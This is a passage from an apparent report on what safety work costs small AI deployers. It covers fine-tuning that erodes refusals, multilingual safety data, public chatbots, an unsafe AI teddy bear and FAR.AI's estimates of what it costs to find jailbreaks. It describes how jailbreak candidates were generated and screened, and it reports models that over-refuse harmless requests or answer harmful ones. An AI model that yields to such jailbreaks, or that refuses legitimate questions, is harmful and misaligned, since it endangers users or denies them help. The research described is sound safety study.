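A deployer can instead limit what fine-tuning changes. Low-rank training does some of this automatically and costs less than full training. In Guo's experiments, it kept the success rate of attacks on Llama to 2.4% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. With 5,000 examples, the rate was 45% for Llama but only 9% for Qwen2.5-7B. The protection therefore depends on the model and weakens with more fine-tuning data.

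SafeLoRA, an existing method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, corrects the add-on after training. It subtracts the parameters of the maker's unaligned model from those of the finished one to estimate which changes made the model safe. Where the add-on departs too far from those changes, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that is consistent with them. It needs no safety data or further training. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, it reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.8%. The safest version gave 2.5% harmful answers, but its accuracy was only 50%. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SafeLoRA reduced both safety and accuracy.

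Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, edit the finished model's parameters to make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. They tested a publicly available medical version of Llama 2 that refused every plainly worded harmful request. A program that searches for misleading strings of text still got past its refusals 31% of the time, and an early form of their edit reduced that to 4%. Using any such method requires someone who can apply it and check that it worked.

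A startup that fine-tunes a rented model leaves the training to the supplier. Even if the supplier screens the data for harmful content, it can't catch this problem, because the data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues suggest that suppliers could add safety examples to every customer's job and test each model before releasing it, which would spread the cost over many customers. Problems have continued on rented models since their study. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the Dolly dataset, and one of its replies threatened to kill the user for voting. The model still refused most harmful requests, so a test that only counted refusals would have missed how bad some of the other answers were.

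### Ten thousand support conversations

Suppose a pet-supplies retailer uses low-rank training to tune Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 of its support conversations. In the closest experiments, which tuned the same model on general instructions, it went on to answer between a third and three fifths of harmful requests. Support conversations may be narrow enough to do less damage, but the retailer has to test its tuned model to find out.

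A first check can use just 20 harmful requests. If the tuned model answers 34% of such requests, the chance that it refuses all 20 is about 1 in 4,000. A check this small can still miss a smaller rise in harmful answers, so a proper test needs more requests. The budget below uses 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones that look harmful. An AI judge scores every answer, and a person reads 300 of them. The budget applies the earlier rates of $2 an hour for a processor and £300 a day for staff, and assumes a training speed close to the one Cao reports for a 30-billion-parameter model.

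| Step | Computing and data | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before and after tuning | $5 | 10 hours, £400 |
| Make 1,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests | $10 to $20 | 1 day, £300 |
| Retrain on all 11,000 examples, one to three times through | $7 to $21 | 1 day, £300 |
| Test again | $2 | 10 hours, £400 |
| Total | $24 to $48 | £1,400 |

The first mixture may fail, as Qi's did, and a second attempt would add about £1,000. The retailer needs to repeat at least the final test for each later update, but it can reuse its safety examples.

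If the retailer never tests the tuned model, it probably won't notice a problem. Its chatbot will answer questions about deliveries and dog food better than before. Suppose the chatbot handles a million messages a month and one in 10,000 is a harmful request. The original model would answer about one of those 100 requests, and the tuned one might answer 34 to 59. The retailer would find out when somebody complained or published an answer.

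Lack of awareness explains this better than lack of money. A firm that can pay an engineer to fine-tune a model can usually find another £1,400, and the 20-request check costs almost nothing. The finding has been public since 2023, but the numbers a firm watches while tuning don't measure the damage and can even improve as safety weakens. In Zhang's experiments, larger adjustments at each step generally improved task accuracy and weakened safety, so a firm that keeps the most accurate version may be keeping a less safe one. A firm that knows about the problem still needs enough skill to avoid making it worse with the wrong free dataset, and some reason to delay a launch for a fault its customers haven't noticed.

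## Public bodies and languages other than English

A housing office has to answer everyone who asks, including people who are ill, frightened or not fluent in the official language. If its chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she cannot appeal against an eviction, she has no other housing office to go to and may lose her home. A pet-supplies retailer, by contrast, can limit its chatbot to deliveries and dog food, offer it in one language and refund anyone it misleads.

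For a public body, the most dangerous answer is often a polite, confident and wrong reply to a legitimate question. Refusals also do harm. A model may refuse to tell someone what happens if she forgot to declare some income, because the question is close to the subject of benefit fraud, but she needs an answer.

Very little ordinary safety data covers wrong advice about rights or benefits. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expands 2,500 harmful prompts from a public English dataset into a much larger multilingual collection. Crime accounts for 35% of the collection, sexual content for 27%, misuse such as malicious code and misinformation for 16%, discrimination for 9%, and privacy and property for 5%. The rest is unlabelled. No category is for wrong advice about rights or benefits.

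Each language also adds a fixed cost. Reading 300 test answers costs about £400 in staff time, so a round of testing in ten languages costs about £4,000. If 100,000 people use the English version and 500 use the Yoruba one, the same test costs 0.4p per English user and 80p per Yoruba user. The Yoruba test also needs a reader who knows both Yoruba and housing law.

### Less useful answers outside English

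Safety training can make answers less useful, and the loss may differ between languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, call this loss the Safety Cost. It has nothing to do with money. For a language $L$, they define it as

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L)$$

which is the probability that a judge finds the unaligned model's answer more helpful than the safety-trained model's answer to the same harmless question. A value of 50% means that the judge had no overall preference.

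They compared four open-weight models with published copies that had been modified to remove the internal signal that triggers refusals. They took 100 questions from each of three sets of harmless requests that look harmful. GPT-4o translated the questions from English, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers. The main comparison covers Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

| Model | Safety Cost in English | Average in the other five languages | Difference in points | Difference when answers are of similar length |
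|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 18% | 37% | +19 | +13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 39% | +11 | +8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 51% | +1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 47% | −10 | −6 |

According to the paper's abstract, non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost, but this holds for only two of the four models. Even for those two, the judge on average preferred the safety-trained model in every language. Removing the refusal signal may have damaged the copies in other ways, so the differences between languages are more informative than the result for any one language.

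Qwen3's results are the hardest to interpret. Yoon and colleagues think its safety training often doesn't work outside English, which would make its answers more useful but less safe. But the evidence is weak, because Qwen3 answered 7% of harmful requests in English and between 3% and 10% in the other languages. Figures in another table in the paper also imply a gap of only about one point.

The result for Gemma and Qwen2.5 is better supported. On ordinary questions that don't look harmful, Gemma's gap shrank from 19 points to 6 and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so most of the loss seems to come from safety training. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, also checked about 100 comparisons each. When both the speaker and the AI judge picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time.

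Refusals explain most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the safety-trained models usually answered, but with fewer practical steps or less complete coverage. For example, a Vietnamese speaker who asks how to remove a violent lodger might get a reply that leaves out the emergency court order, and an over-refusal test would still count that reply as a success.

Protection can also vary by language. Llama answered 8% of harmful requests in English and 16% in Vietnamese. A public body that tested only in English would miss both problems.

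### Making safety data from templates

Translating English safety data is an obvious way to produce it in another language, but a well-aligned model often refuses to translate harmful requests, and the translations keep English names and settings. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid the refusals by removing the harmful words before translation.

In the question about how much antifreeze would kill the neighbour's dog, a model replaces the harmful parts with labelled gaps, leaving "How much [substance] would kill [target]?" This template is harmless, so a model will translate it. Another model checks the translation, and the first one writes two paraphrases, then fills the gaps directly in the new language. One set of fillings makes the question harmful again. A second makes it harmless, for example by asking how much vinegar would kill the moss on a patio. A third uses local groups, places and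 events from a list that a model has compiled for each language. AI judges check the finished prompts.

The 2,500 English prompts became 1.84 million in 44 languages. Each translated template yielded about 17 prompts, which greatly reduced the translation work. A person checking one language for a public body could read 2,500 main templates instead of about 42,000 finished prompts.

Unpaid native speakers checked a small sample, and the time they took gives a rough price for human annotation in a smaller language. Each session covered 40 prompts in about half an hour. A session would cost $15 at the $30 an hour that one large annotation platform pays, or $50 at the $100 an hour that OpenAI apparently paid its specialist testers. Checking all 1.84 million prompts at this pace would take 23,000 hours and cost about $690,000 at the lower rate. An AI judge could check them once for $550 to $1,100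 at the prices given earlier for AI verdicts.

Finding qualified people may be harder than paying them. Neuwinger and colleagues prepared forms in 60 languages but received answers in only 11, all European except Chinese. Pay might have attracted more people, but the study also required experience in AI safety or content moderation, which probably ruled out most speakers of Yoruba or Nepali.

Raters gave the prompts in the sample an average of 4.4 out of 5 for natural wording, but the averages were only 3.4 in Greek and 3.6 in French, each rated by one person. The raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They thought some prompts labeled harmless still looked harmful, often because the request was only softened or presented as fiction. This is a serious weakness for a public body, which mostly gets harmless questions and needs good examples of them.

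Training on the data still worked well. The table shows four small models before and after supervised training followed by preference training on their own answers. The first two columns of results are averages across languages, on prompts the team had kept out of training.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 10.3% to 1.4% | 10.3% to 6.3% | 63.3% to 51.4% |
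| Apertus 1.5 8B (2026) | 2.3% to 1.3% | 23.2% to 6.0% | 80.2% to 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% to 2.0% | 4.5% to 5.3% | 84.0% to 68.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% to 2.9% | 2.7% to 19.8% | 83.0% to 76.2% |

Languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it, so a public body may not need a separate dataset for every language it serves. But all four models got worse at maths, by 7 to 16 points, and Olmo began refusing a fifth of harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that some of the loss in maths came from the quality of the ordinary instructions they mixed in. An office that calculates benefits would have to fix the loss in maths before using the model.

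### Switzerland's Apertus

A government can also pay for its own model. In Switzerland, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, the public model mentioned earlier. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which comes in 8 and 70 billion parameter versions.

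Other models made nearly all the judgments used to align it. The team took prompts from a dataset published by the Allen Institute for AI and threw away the original answers and labels. For the larger model, 24 other models wrote new answers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following. This produced 245,898 preference pairs. Human judgments at $5 to $20 each would have cost $1.2 million to $4.9 million, while AI judgments at the prices given earlier would have cost roughly $2,500 to $4,900. The team then trained both sizes on their own answers, which a smaller Qwen model judged for helpfulness alone.

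The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, had one more training stage. It was based on a Swiss charter, a published statement of the principles the model should follow. Apertus answered 8,354 English safety prompts, a Qwen model from a Chinese company suggested how each answer could follow the charter better, and Apertus was trained on the suggestions. This took 256 processor-hours, or about $500 at $2 an hour. When Apertus criticised its own answers instead, it followed the charter better but scored about 3% lower on maths, so the team chose Qwen.

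The team left the charter stage out of the larger model's training because it seemed to make the model worse at maths. After the release, they traced the problem to a setting that differed between two training runs. They already had the data and a supercomputer, so the delay to this safety step was due to an engineering mistake.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested the smaller Apertus 1.5 in 60 languages. One of the colleagues, Schlag, also helps lead the Apertus project, which makes the unflattering results more believable.

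| Language | Translated harmful requests answered | The same with local details | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.1% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| French | 0.7% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Italian | 0.9% | 1.1% | 30.3% |
| Swahili | 8.4% | 12.4% | 14.1% |
| Yoruba | 15.5% | 21.2% | 3.1% |
| Hausa | 11.1% | 38.6% | 0.0% |

In the three Swiss national languages tested (German, French and Italian), the model almost never answered a harmful request but refused about a third of the harmless ones. In Hausa and Yoruba, it refused almost no harmless requests but answered many harmful ones. Some of the refusals were probably reasonable, given the doubts about the "harmless" labels, but Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5% of the same prompts on average.

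This pattern would be expected if English safety training, along with its excess caution, carried over to well-covered languages and weakened in the others. Xu and colleagues found no measurable benefit from adding more safety prompts to the charter stage. Training on the multilingual prompts and their harmless twins did help, cutting the model's average refusals from 23% to 6%.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

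*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, in which AI Singapore, based at the National University of Singapore, adapted two of NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to Southeast Asian languages. Adapting the smaller one took about 4,500 processor-hours, which would cost $9,000 at $2 an hour, though processors this new usually cost more.

After further training on regional text, the models learned from AI Singapore's own instruction examples and from a much larger NVIDIA model, which scored their answers word by word. The description of this training mentions no separate safety data. The models' safety therefore depends largely on the safety behavior NVIDIA had already trained into them and how much of it survived the adaptation.

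The safety test doesn't settle that, because it measures whether a model can recognise culturally inappropriate prompts and responses, which is a different skill from answering them safely. The fine-tuning experiments showed that a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still distinguishing them internally from harmless ones. The report's list of the models' limitations includes safety trade-offs that vary by language.

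General ability varies by language too. On AI Singapore's own tests, the larger model scores 73 in Malay and 56 in Tamil, both official languages of Singapore. The adaptation raised the Tamil score from 22.

Tamil also costs more to process. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and produces about five times as many for Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. Running and screening a Tamil conversation therefore costs about five times as much. In the formula for safety cost per user, Tamil speakers have both a smaller $n$ and a larger $v$.

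### New York City's business chatbot

Most public bodies will rent a model instead, as New York City did. In October 2023 it launched a chatbot for business owners on MyCity, its website for public services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on the city's web pages.

In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops they could refuse cash. City or state law forbids all three. Ten members of The Markup's staff separately asked whether landlords had to accept vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer.

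The city had labelled the chatbot a pilot and warned that it might make mistakes. After the report, the city strengthened the warning and kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down. He called it unusable and put its cost at about half a million dollars.

More refusal data would not have prevented these faults, because the chatbot should answer a landlord's question about vouchers. The usual safety metrics would also have missed the problem. The attack success rate covers only harmful requests and the over-refusal rate counts only refusals, so a wrong answer to a harmless question raises neither. More preference data from general annotators might even have made the answers worse, since few of them know New York housing law and a clear, confident answer tends to look like a good one.

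Test questions with answers checked by a lawyer would probably have caught it. They also count as alignment data in the sense used here, but are a very different purchase. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each of 300 common questions about housing, wages and trading rules would work for 50 hours. Even at the $400 an hour that AI laboratories have offered attorneys, that would cost $20,000, about 4% of the chatbot's reported cost. All ten of The Markup's staff got the same wrong answer to the voucher question, so asking it once would very likely have exposed that fault.

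After a fault is found, somebody has to correct it. The city could have given the chatbot a checked answer to the voucher question, or sent such questions to staff.

Price therefore explains little of what went wrong in New York. A lack of skill may explain why the city launched the chatbot with these faults, if nobody involved knew that a system drawing on official pages could still contradict the law. It doesn't explain why the city kept the chatbot running after journalists published a list of its errors. The voucher answer was most likely to harm tenants looking for a home, who were not the chatbot's users and might never learn why a landlord had turned them away.

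## Three worked budgets: a startup, an open-weight fine-tuner and a public body

The budgets below add up what three deployers would spend on judgments, tests and training runs in their first year, because the price of each item alone doesn't show whether a small deployer can afford them all. The startup rents a model through an API. The fine-tuner is a small team that customises an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model and runs it. The public body rents a model and serves people in ten languages. Each handles a million exchanges a month, so the budgets can be compared.

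### The price of hosted screening

Many deployers will pay another company to screen their messages. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the price list for Amazon's hosted AI service, lists each of the main filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. An exchange of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 characters of English, or five text units after rounding up. One filter costs the startup $750 a month, slightly more than the $700 it pays for the model at average prices. Two filters, one for harmful content and one for topics the startup wants to avoid, cost $18,000 a year.

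AWS announced price cuts of 80% and 85% for these two filters in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). At the old prices, the startup would have paid about $105,000 a year.

OpenAI's moderation service screens text for free, scoring it in 13 categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. Customers on OpenAI's free tier can send 5,000 requests a day, and the limit rises as they spend more. The startup has about 33,000 exchanges a day, so it needs a higher limit, which it can probably get if it rents its model from OpenAI. A fine-tuner that buys nothing from OpenAI could screen only about 15% of its traffic this way. Microsoft also has a free tier, but its monthly allowance of 5,000 text records would last either deployer less than an hour.

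The fine-tuner's cheapest option is probably a small guard model. AWS hosts one from OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, for $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. If each check includes a 1,000-token policy and a 200-token verdict, screening every exchange costs about $2,200 a year.

### The assumptions

The table lists the inputs to the budgets. Where a row has two values, the low case uses the smaller and the high case the larger.

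| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $400 a day | Assumed: the earlier £300, at $1.33 to the pound |
| Traffic | 1 million exchanges a month, 1,000 tokens each | Assumed |
| Days to set up and run the first tests, startup | 10 or 30 | Assumed |
| The same, fine-tuner | 15 or 50 | Assumed |
| The same, public body | 50 or 143 | Low assumed, high sourced from Ofcom's exercise |
| Reviewing flagged messages | 1 hour a week or 1 hour a working day | Assumed |
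| Retests in a year | 4 or 12, with 300 answers per language at 2 minutes each | Assumed |
| AI-written examples and test requests | 1 to 2 cents each | Price sourced from Banerjee and colleagues |
| Human preference data, fine-tuner (high case) | 2,000 judgments at $20 | Price sourced from Interconnects, number assumed |
| Specialist to check test answers, startup (high case) | 50 hours at $100 | Rate sourced from Ofcom, hours assumed |
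| Lawyer to check test answers, public body (high case) | 50 hours at $400 | Rate sourced from PYMNTS, hours assumed |
| Native speakers to check questions in nine more languages | 34 hours at $30 or $100 | Rates and speed sourced, number of questions assumed |
| Automated test run | $10 per language | Calculated from sourced prices |
| Outside red-teamers (high case) | 10 days, or 30 for the public body, at £3,000 | Rate sourced from the Digital Marketplace, days assumed |
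| Training, fine-tuner | 5 runs at $7, or 13 runs of 10 hours at $80 an hour | High rate sourced from AWS, the rest assumed or calculated |
| Hosted filters (high case) | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | Sourced from AWS |

The fine-tuner retrains its model before each retest, which adds a day of work. The $80 an hour is AWS's price for reinforcement fine-tuning, a hosted service that generates answers, scores them and trains the model on the results. A team that can do this itself would rent a processor for about $2 an hour.

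In its high case, the public body also pays for a check that compares each answer with the official pages behind it. AWS charges $0.10 per 1,000 text units for this and counts the source text as well as the answer. With 10,000 characters of source text per exchange, the check costs $16,800 a year. This check might have caught some of the New York chatbot's errors, which fall outside all 13 of OpenAI's categories.

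The staff rate has the weakest support of any input, and it affects the totals more than most. It comes to $88,000 a year for 220 working days, and an experienced machine-learning engineer can cost far more. The last row of the next table doubles the staff time, which has the same effect as doubling the rate.

### The totals

The staff row covers work by the deployer's own employees, apart from retesting, which has its own row.

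| First-year cost | Startup | Fine-tuner | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or safety data | $10 to $5,000 | $20 to $40,000 | $1,000 to $23,400 |
| Training compute | $0 | $35 to $10,400 | $0 |
| Red-teaming: computing and outside help | $10 to $40,000 | $10 to $40,000 | $100 to $120,000 |
| Screening in use | $0 to $18,000 | $2,200 to $18,000 | $0 to $34,800 |
| Staff time | $6,800 to $23,600 | $8,800 to $31,600 | $22,800 to $68,800 |
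| Retesting | $2,100 to $6,400 | $3,700 to $11,200 | $21,300 to $64,000 |
| **Total** | **$8,900 to $93,000** | **$14,800 to $151,000** | **$45,200 to $311,000** |
| Total if AI or free data replaces human data | $8,900 to $88,000 | $14,800 to $111,000 | $44,200 to $288,000 |
| Total if staff time doubles | $17,900 to $123,000 | $27,300 to $194,000 | $89,400 to $444,000 |

In the low cases, staff time and retesting by the deployer's own employees make up over 97% of the total for the startup and the public body, and 85% for the fine-tuner. In the high cases, outside red-teamers are the largest cost for the startup and the public body. For the fine-tuner, they tie with human preference data for the largest cost. Training compute is under 10% of every total.

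Replacing human data with AI feedback or a free dataset saves the fine-tuner about a quarter of its high budget. It saves the startup only 5%, because a company that rents its model has little data to buy. The public body could save 8%, but it would lose the lawyer and the native speakers, who are most likely to notice a wrong answer. A free dataset also needs testing because it can make a model less safe, as BeaverTails did in Fang's experiments.

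Doubling the staff time roughly doubles every low total and raises the high totals by 28% to 43%. For the startup and the public body, this matters much more than the price of data. In the fine-tuner's high case, the extra staff time costs about as much as the human data ($43,000 against $40,000).

Human data would make up most of the fine-tuner's budget only if it bought far more of it. Lambert's "smaller" contract of $500,000 would raise its high budget to about $611,000, with 82% going to data. Alignment data would therefore price a small deployer out of safety if it needed such a contract, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a team starting from a finished model needs a few thousand examples at most.

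The startup's low budget equals 22 days of one employee's work, and its high budget is slightly more than a full-time salary. With 10,000 users, the startup would spend between 89 cents and $9.30 per user, compared with $50 for the data contract alone. A company with three employees would notice even the low figure, mostly because the employee would otherwise spend those 22 days building the product. The public body's low budget is about 9% of what New York's chatbot reportedly cost, and its high budget is more than 60%.

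The public body's retesting costs come almost entirely from covering ten languages. Reading 300 answers in each language takes a total of 100 hours per round, so monthly retests would take 160 working days a year. It could instead test its busiest languages monthly and the others quarterly, but speakers of the less-used languages, who have the fewest other places to ask, would then be the most likely to encounter a fault that testing had not yet caught.

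Screening is the only budget item that grows with traffic. The GOV.UK Chat pilots received 26,000 questions in 18 months. At that rate, even the public body's full set of filters would cost about $50 a year.

### What developers do in practice

A deployer can have the money for these tasks and still not do them. Gao and colleagues asked 86 survey respondents how often they carried out eight safety practices. 84% said they tested their models for harmful or unreliable output regularly or as a priority, and 73% said the same about testing for misuse. Collecting users' feedback about safety had the lowest average score, and 13% said they never did it, although it needs little more than a form and someone to read it.

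Work at the start of a project was rarer still. Only five of the 16 interviewees described checking a model's safety record before using it, and only three described working out which subjects would be sensitive for their users. Both take a few hours. A pet-supplies retailer that skipped them might choose a model that loses its refusals easily, and then spend days repairing it.

Gao and colleagues compared developers' concerns with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm and near-harm from AI. Unreliable models featured in 50% of the incidents, and irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance on a system's output, in 31%. Survey respondents rated that kind of use as the least important of eight concerns, though they still gave it 4.2 out of 5. The comparison suggests that developers pay too little attention to what people will do with a product. However,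 the database includes self-driving cars and other systems very different from a chatbot, so the percentages don't show how chatbots fail.

The interviews support all three explanations for weak safety work. A developer at a small company working on a safety-critical product said "we don't have a big budget". Another, at a medium-sized company, said the team had no safety specialist. A third, at a large organisation, mentioned disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures, which is a problem of incentives rather than size. The survey respondents' complaints about staff and money overlap, because a company with more money could hire more people.

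The study is less informative about organisation size. Only five interviewees worked for small organisations, and Gao and colleagues don't break the survey results down by size of employer. They contrast a small team that relied on a verbal agreement to keep sensitive devices in the office with what they call a large company, which required encryption, but their table lists the second company as small too. Another small organisation, which was building speech recognition for children in rural areas, took on the quite demanding task of working with local groups to record the accents its model had trouble with.

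More recent evidence comes from a few founders rather than a survey. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the founders interviewed thought of AI safety mainly as cybersecurity. Jean-Denis Greze, who co-founded Town, a startup that makes an AI assistant, said that round-the-clock security monitoring had once cost more than it was worth, but no longer did. Erik Bernhardsson of Modal, which provides computing for AI, said his company had partly replaced costly outside security consultants with AI models. These are good examples of high prices holding back safety work until the prices fell. But they concern break-ins, where the company itself is the victim and has a strong reason to pay for protection. It has less reason to pay to prevent a bad answer to a customer's child, because the harm falls on someone else.

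### FoloToy's teddy bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, November 2025) reports tests of AI toys done for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. One of the toys was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the small company FoloToy, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches in a house. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual topics in detail and introduced some of them itself.

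Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket that also costs $99, did much better. It refused to answer most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the toy probably relies partly on the same supplier. A third toy, Miko 3, remembered little or nothing from one question to the next, so its conversations had less chance to drift.

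The comparison suggests that a toy at this price can have working safeguards, but it doesn't show what either company spent on them. The toys' answers also varied between conversations, and Murray and colleagues cite a newspaper report that another Curio toy revealed where to find dangerous objects when questioned more persistently. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested three toys, including Miko 3, and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children, so FoloToy's problem was an extreme case of a common one.

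Finding it would have been cheap. At the staff rate used here, twenty hour-long conversations would cost about $1,100, roughly the price of eleven bears. In a statement published by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, R.J. Cross, one of the PIRG researchers, said that toy companies could easily have spotted many of the faults if they had looked more diligently.

OpenAI's free moderation service would probably have flagged the sexual answers too, since it has a category for them. It has no category for telling a child where the knives are, so FoloToy would have needed its own rule for that. The service also returns its scores only after the model has finished its answer, so a talking toy that used it would have to pause before speaking, which makes conversation less natural. This drawback is no greater for a small company than for a large one.

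FoloToy fixed its AI teddy bear quickly. OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. It then spent "a full week" on review, testing and stronger safeguards, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*. If five employees did nothing else that week, their time cost about $10,000, roughly the price of 100 bears. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that the bear still cost $99 when it returned, but ran on a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

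FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* cites a later PIRG test that found Kumma "better behaved". *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that in that test the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. FoloToy had changed both its model and its rules, so outsiders can't tell which change helped most. A company that could fix the bear in a week and then sell it at the same price could almost certainly have afforded the fix before launch.

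Lack of skill may be part of the explanation. FoloToy may not have known that safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, although OpenAI had said so publicly that August. Weak incentives fit the timing better. FoloToy says it paused sales as soon as it learned of the problems, but it learned of them from a consumer group. By then it stood to lose its customers and its supplier.

Suppliers could apply that pressure before a product goes on sale, but most don't seem to. Futurism's *Model Behavior* describes a follow-up in which PIRG signed up as a developer with five model companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for children. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Even the startup's low budget of 22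 days is far longer than that, and nobody would stop a company in a hurry from skipping those days.

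## Does measured safety follow the developer's budget?

A small deployer depends on its model's developer for most of the model's safety, so it matters whether the richest developers also make the safest models. The published tests described here can't be used to determine this directly, because they measure how models behave and don't include what developers spent on safety. The nearest substitute for that figure is the developer's overall wealth, which is a poor measure because a rich company can still spend little on safety.

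### The price of breaking four leading models

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for each of four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They call a jailbreak universal if it gets specific, usable help with at least 75% of the requests about one kind of threat, so that an attacker could keep reusing it.

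The team started from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. The team tried each candidate on eight requests per threat. If a candidate worked on at least half of those, the team tried it on 24 new requests. Candidates that passed this second round were tested on all 72.

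The headline price is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, made by SpaceXAI, the search found 63 at about $58 each, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700. But an attacker needs only one, and ten slight variations on one idea are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the bill for an attacker who stops at the first success:

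$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\right] \times \frac{V}{W} \times r$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt, $V$ is the number of candidates, $s$ is the share of them that pass the eight-request check, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both that check and a confirmation on 103 requests. The factor $r$ raises the cost when the successes are near-duplicates. If a tenth of the candidates pass the check, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103.

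When a search finds nothing, $W$ is close to zero and the formula gives a very large cost. The team then sets $W$ to 3, the largest expected number of successes consistent with seeing none at 95% confidence, so the resulting cost is a minimum.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-made candidates | Average cost of finding one | Cost if the attacker stops at one |
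|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The ranges in the last column leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

All four developers are rich, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, their makers' flagship models at the time, still had weaknesses, so money alone does not make a model safe. Timm and colleagues say SpaceXAI and Google could fix these weaknesses with defences that rivals have publicly described and already use. They also think the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic began using its screening in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences that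 July.

The figures are better for ranking the models than for pricing an attack, because they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The two methods also give different results for where Grok is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for cyber requests, the lowest price for any threat. By the second method, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four weak areas, at $206. The announcement also says $58 is enough to extract harmful information in every domain, which overstates the result, given the search's results in biology.

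The minimum is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for biology on Grok and Gemini. This figure reflects how far the team searched, and the true cost could be slightly or vastly higher. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are stronger but more expensive to run. In a hand-checked sample, the automated judges missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks, and nobody tested whether the dangerous answers were correct.

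These gaps probably don't change the ranking. The team even screened the two strong models at a lower reasoning setting than the others, which generally makes a model easier to break. A more serious problem is that all 360 requests were harmful, so a company could do well on this leaderboard by refusing most questions about chemistry, and the results would not show it.

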